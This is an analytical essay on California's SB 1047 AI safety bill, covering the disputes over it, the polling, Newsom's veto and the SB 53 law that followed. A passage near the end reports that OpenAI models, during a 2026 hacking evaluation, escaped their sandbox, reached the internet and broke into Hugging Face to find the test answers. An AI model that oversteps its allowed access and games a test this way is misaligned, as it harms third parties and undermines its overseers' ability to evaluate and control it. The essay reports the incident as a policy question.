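Until August, the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk, and said this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Critics often said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". The researchers would have been right about such a standard, since nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, but the bill did not contain it.

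Andreessen Horowitz answered that this was the only guidance the bill gave. A developer would know that it did not need to be certain, but not how certain it had to be. Auditors also had no standard AI safety tests to apply. This is a much better objection than the one about proof, and supporters did not fully answer it. Wiener told Lofgren that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never passing a law. That is a fair argument for acting under uncertainty, but developers would still have had to guess what a court would accept.

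In August, Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care." Brookings thought critics' exaggerations had probably contributed to the change. It also thought the new standard was likely less demanding but more predictable, because courts had applied it for hundreds of years.

Supporters contradicted each other about whether the bill required developers to follow outside standards. The campaign's explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that developers of risky models must "follow guidance" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. When House Democrats objected that the bill required developers to follow NIST guidance on testing that did not yet exist, Gandhi replied that the bill did not require this.

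The explainer fits the bill as it stood before 20 June, when it told developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's. Gandhi correctly described the later version then before the legislature, which only required developers to "consider" that guidance. Even under the later version, a developer that ignored NIST's advice would have found it hard to show reasonable care. Gandhi was less accurate in saying that NIST had already released the guidance in July, because the document was a draft, as Wiener had told Lofgren.

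### Companies leaving California

Y Combinator argued that the bill would not cover companies outside California and so would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered that moving would not help, because the bill, like the state's data privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California. To avoid it, a company would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. Gandhi and the letter to Lofgren repeated the point.

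Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the bill contained no such rule. Neither the June text nor the final one mentioned doing business in California. Both defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one heavily enough, regardless of location. The privacy law that Wiener cited, by contrast, expressly applies to companies that do business in the state.

Moving to Texas would not necessarily have freed a company from the bill. As written, the bill covered developers everywhere, which is broader than Wiener's description. Andreessen Horowitz relied on the legal presumption that state laws stop at the state's borders. A court applying that presumption might have refused to apply the bill to the training of a model in Texas, but it would have had less reason to exempt the release of that model to Californians. The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional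 because it would burden interstate commerce too heavily. A lawyer can plead both arguments as alternatives, but a law that companies could escape by moving would burden other states much less. A sentence limiting the bill to developers who did business in California would have made Wiener's position safer, but oddly, nobody added one after the firm pointed out the gap.

The economic evidence was thin on both sides. Wiener said that predictions of an exodus before the privacy law had been wrong, and that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" as centers of technology. Andreessen Horowitz answered that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas. Neither the job losses nor the moves showed how much regulation had contributed. The firm's best example was from Europe, where Apple and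 Meta had recently held back AI products because of EU rules. That example supports the House Democrats' fear that companies might "simply not release models in California" more than the fear that they would relocate. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley's economy, who expected a reasonable law with a small compliance burden to strengthen the region's advantage.

OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco a year after the veto, but this does not settle the dispute, because neither company had to comply with SB 1047. Wiener's later law, SB 53, is a better test.

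### Lofgren's wider objection

Lofgren mainly objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI was already causing. Wiener replied that the bill was about attacks on power grids and new pathogens, which national security officials took seriously, and not about scenarios from *Terminator*. He also listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, most of them about deepfakes, discrimination or labeling AI content. He explained that California usually passes laws one subject at a time, while Congress often combines subjects.

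The list is a good answer to the charge of neglect. Wiener was more careful than his ally Gandhi about the evidence for catastrophic risk. Wiener wrote that models were "rapidly approaching" a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. Gandhi wrote that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring such weapons, a much stronger claim than the public evidence supported at the time.

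Wiener also rejected Lofgren's suggestion that the bill was moving too fast, since he had published his outline almost a year earlier. Like the professors, he and Gandhi argued that California had to act because Congress had not.

### The August concessions and Anthropic

The most important of the August amendments changed when the Attorney General could act. To reassure startups, Wiener had told the two firms in July that the bill allowed a lawsuit "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". This was wrong, because the June text, as summarized by the Assembly privacy committee, allowed court orders and damages in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The campaign's explainer also mentioned developers who "threaten public safety". Brookings went further and reported that the pre-August text would have let the Attorney General sue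 over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

Brookings overstated the amendment's effect when it wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. In the final text, a similar limit applied to the main fines, but the harm did not have to be catastrophic. Before anyone was hurt, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to stop violating the law. The blogger Zvi read the text the same way in *Guide to SB 1047*. A careless company that had not yet caused harm would have faced a court order but no large fine, which is a real loss of deterrence, though a smaller one than Brookings described.

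Wiener also gave up the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certificates, accredited auditors and adjusted the thresholds. The division would have advised the Attorney General, who alone could sue, though some opponents had said it would have "police powers" to jail researchers. The amendments kept the powers that mattered most to developers. The existing Government Operations Agency would have taken over the rules on thresholds and audits, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve changes to the thresholds.

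Another change addressed Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests. The final text exempted the safety protocols and the auditors' reports from such requests.

According to Brookings, Anthropic had asked for the limit on lawsuits filed before any harm occurred. Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to train covered models, and unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta, it had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the new version was much better and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, although the company was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

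Supporters could fairly cite this as evidence that a leading developer found the requirements bearable, since Anthropic would have had to pay for the tests and audits itself. But Anthropic had helped to soften the bill, and the main change it won also reduced its own exposure to lawsuits.

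## Polls, the veto and the law that followed

Supporters of SB 1047 said that 77 percent of California's voters backed it, while opponents had a poll showing 28 percent support. Both figures came from surveys of likely voters taken less than three months apart. Most of the difference seems to come from what the pollsters told people before asking their opinion.

The higher figure is from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). In May the firm described a proposal under which companies would test their most powerful AI systems before release, add reasonable safeguards if a system could cause a catastrophe, and answer to the Attorney General if they failed. The firm mentioned no costs or arguments against the proposal. Support rose to 82 percent after respondents heard more about the main provisions.

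The lower figure is from the polling firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, by the firm's partner Rosenblatt (2024), includes the full questions. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not "implement orders from state bureaucrats". They read nothing in the bill's favor. The claim about startups was wrong for nearly all of them, given the bill's $100 million threshold. Even after reading this introduction, only 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill.

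In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter AI regulation, gave poll respondents both sides' arguments and found 59 percent in favor of the bill and 20 percent against (Future of Life Institute, *SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). After criticism of earlier polling, AIPI's director wrote new questions in September with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. In that poll, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it (AIPI, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). That same week, YouGov ran a national poll for Economic Security Project Action, the parent group of one of the bill's sponsors, which was published as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

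| Poll | Who commissioned it | Dates (2024) | Sample | Wording | Support–oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Not named in its memo | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Duties and dangers, no opposing argument | 77% support, then 82% after more information |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59–20 |
| Bold Decision | Not named in its memo; opponents released it, according to Astral Codex Ten | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on startups, "state bureaucrats", companies leaving | 28–46 |
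| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same text as David Binder Research | 78–12; 80–20 for signing, with no "not sure" option |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | AIPI, in partnership with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides, agreed between them | 62–25 |

The joint poll is the best guide to public opinion on the bill. An opponent of the bill agreed to the questions, the respondents were likely California voters, and the description of the bill included the audits, the new state board and the Attorney General's lawsuits. But the first question gave only one objection, that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. When the pollsters added more arguments, the margin narrowed to 54–28. When they named prominent people on each side, such as Hinton and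 Musk for the bill and Pelosi against it, the margin fell to 48–33. AIPI took its headline from the most favorable of the three questions, but supporters outnumbered opponents on all of them.

The campaign preferred to cite larger numbers. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presented the national result as similar to the 77 percent support found in California. YouGov had reused David Binder Research's description almost word for word, so the agreement mainly shows that the same one-sided text gets about the same answer in both places. The 80 percent came from a question that offered only "sign it" or "reject it". When AIPI asked Californians in July whether Newsom should sign, 52 percent said yes, 14 percent said no and 34 percent were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, 79 percent favored signing, so the national figure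 is compatible with only a bare majority in favor when people can say they are unsure.

On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action listed "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition. The figure came from a May poll, taken before most of the amendments, in which 77% of respondents approved of a paragraph describing the bill. It would have been fair to say that about six in ten likely voters favored the bill after being given a short account of both sides.

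Few voters seem to have felt strongly about the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent said their state representative's support for it would make no difference to their vote. A governor could probably veto it without much fear of the voters.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did not, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

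His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading, and pointed to work already under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration.

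Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The veto message did make both complaints, but they are compatible. If size is a poor guide to danger, a rule based on size will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.

Astral Codex Ten answered that nobody wanted SB 1047 to cover small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that it would not, and supporters had given them. The blog's better argument was that if a terrorist group fine-tunes a model to help it build a weapon, a rule aimed at the final user relies on the terrorists to obey California law. This seems right for the harms that the bill addressed, which depend on what a model can do, whoever uses it. Newsom's approach makes more sense for discrimination in hiring or errors in medicine, which SB 1047 did not try to prevent.

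Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that a bill shaped by leading AI researchers had no empirical basis. Newsom had some grounds for this criticism, since the professors had offered expert judgment but no test results. But the bill would have made developers run tests and keep the records, which is one way to get the evidence he wanted. Zvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. Wiener's most practical complaint was that the governor's office had not raised these points while he could still amend the bill.

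### Donors and industry

Many supporters thought the stated reasons for the veto were not the real ones. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry". Earlier that month she had accused a few technology companies of running a multimillion-dollar campaign against the bill, without saying where the figure came from.

Astral Codex Ten gave the most detailed version, relying partly on anonymous supporters. It reported that the investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had helped organize the technology industry against it. It also reported that Conway had "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. It conjectured that Newsom owed Conway favors and repaid them with the veto, but acknowledged that Conway's reasons for caring about the bill were not fully clear. It added that something "vaguely similar probably applies"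 to two other investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. It cited no document or named witness connecting a donation to the decision, and Newsom also had donors who supported the bill, including J.J. Abrams.

The industry had access to Newsom and used it. Whether this changed his mind is unknown, and a governor worried about California's lead in AI might have vetoed the bill even without any donors.

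The blog also mocked the advisers Newsom appointed on the day of the veto, including Fei-Fei Li, and clearly expected little from them. That prediction was wrong, because their report became the basis of the law he signed a year later.

### The size objection two years later

Newsom's point about size has held up better than his critics expected, though for a different reason from the one he gave. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had produced much of the progress that people had credited to computing power.

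SB 1047 would therefore have missed most of the year's models from one of the three or four leading developers. It might still have covered the strongest, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guessed. Lowering the computing threshold later would not have helped, because if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the missed models would also have fallen below the fixed dollar threshold.

The supporters' concessions widened this gap. The early bill included a test of likely performance and had no dollar threshold, so it would probably have covered the efficient Claude models. Wiener dropped that test as he tried to assure smaller companies that the bill would not affect them.

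None of this fully vindicates the veto. Newsom had warned about small, specialized models, but these were general-purpose models from a very rich company. He also signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he can hardly have thought that the threshold ruled out a law.

Anthropic had described that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December that the company had been proposing 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, and thought regulators should also look at a model's capabilities. Capabilities are difficult to measure. Kaplan considered one possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model has learned to compress text in its first stage of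 training. It leaves out what the model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Li led Newsom's working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check the disclosures. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report.

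Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice (by then also called Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 with a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, but Nathan Calvin, its spokesman on SB 1047, became Encode's general counsel. Anthropic and Stuart Russell supported the new bill, and Russell repeated the comparison with sandwich shops in *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Russell and the other three professors also backed SB 813, a separate California bill to let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, who would then have a defense in some injury lawsuits.

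The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 the bill required annual outside audits from 2030 and protected contractors who reported dangers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September both provisions had been removed, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the full set of duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. The committee wrote that these changes answered the opposition's concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

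| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before release; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize the results |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None required |
| Liability | Attorney General could sue for damages | No new liability for harm caused by AI |
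| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks |
| CalCompute | 14 members to plan it by January 2026, if funded | 14 members to plan it by January 2027, if funded |

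The largest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in who sets the standard for developers. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own standard and breaks the law if it fails to publish it, departs from it or misleads the public about it. A company could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. Penalties are also far smaller under SB 53. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 could have been ten times SB 53's maximum.

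The new law also narrowed the whistleblower protections, which even critics of SB 1047 had liked. An engineer who noticed a danger outside their own job might not be protected, and Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) is harshly critical of the result. CalCompute survived almost unchanged, but it was still only a plan that needed money.

SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers assess the risks of models they use only internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office called this the first such rule in the world. After the veto, Ball had suggested that supporters break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency, whistleblower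 protection and audits. SB 53 roughly covers transparency and whistleblower protection but does not require audits.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their safety filters off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state, because SB 53 covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and exempts deception during such safety evaluations. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

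The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have covered the hack. That version made a loss of control over a model reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property", but the September amendments cut those words. A lower computing threshold alone would not have made the hack reportable, since nobody was hurt, though IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed the threshold for the law's failure to cover it.

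Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is plausible because the vetoed bill required developers to report a model acting on its own if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill would have applied only if the models involved were large enough, and OpenAI has not published their training costs. Calvin argued that SB 1047 would also have led to mandatory audits and more precautions against such a loss of control. An annual audit might well have missed the flaw, but it would have been compulsory, whereas the outside researchers who studied the hack worked on OpenAI's terms and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

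Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Representatives Lofgren and Ro Khanna did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wanted a federal regulator. OpenAI, which had also opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53.

Enforcement had barely begun. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack. He had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

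President Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Wiener called the order outrageous and proposed SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, and in November California was still implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) noted that the law had by then inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, but argued that California still needed better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

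The idea of compulsory outside checks returned in December 2026. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) described the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the model development process.
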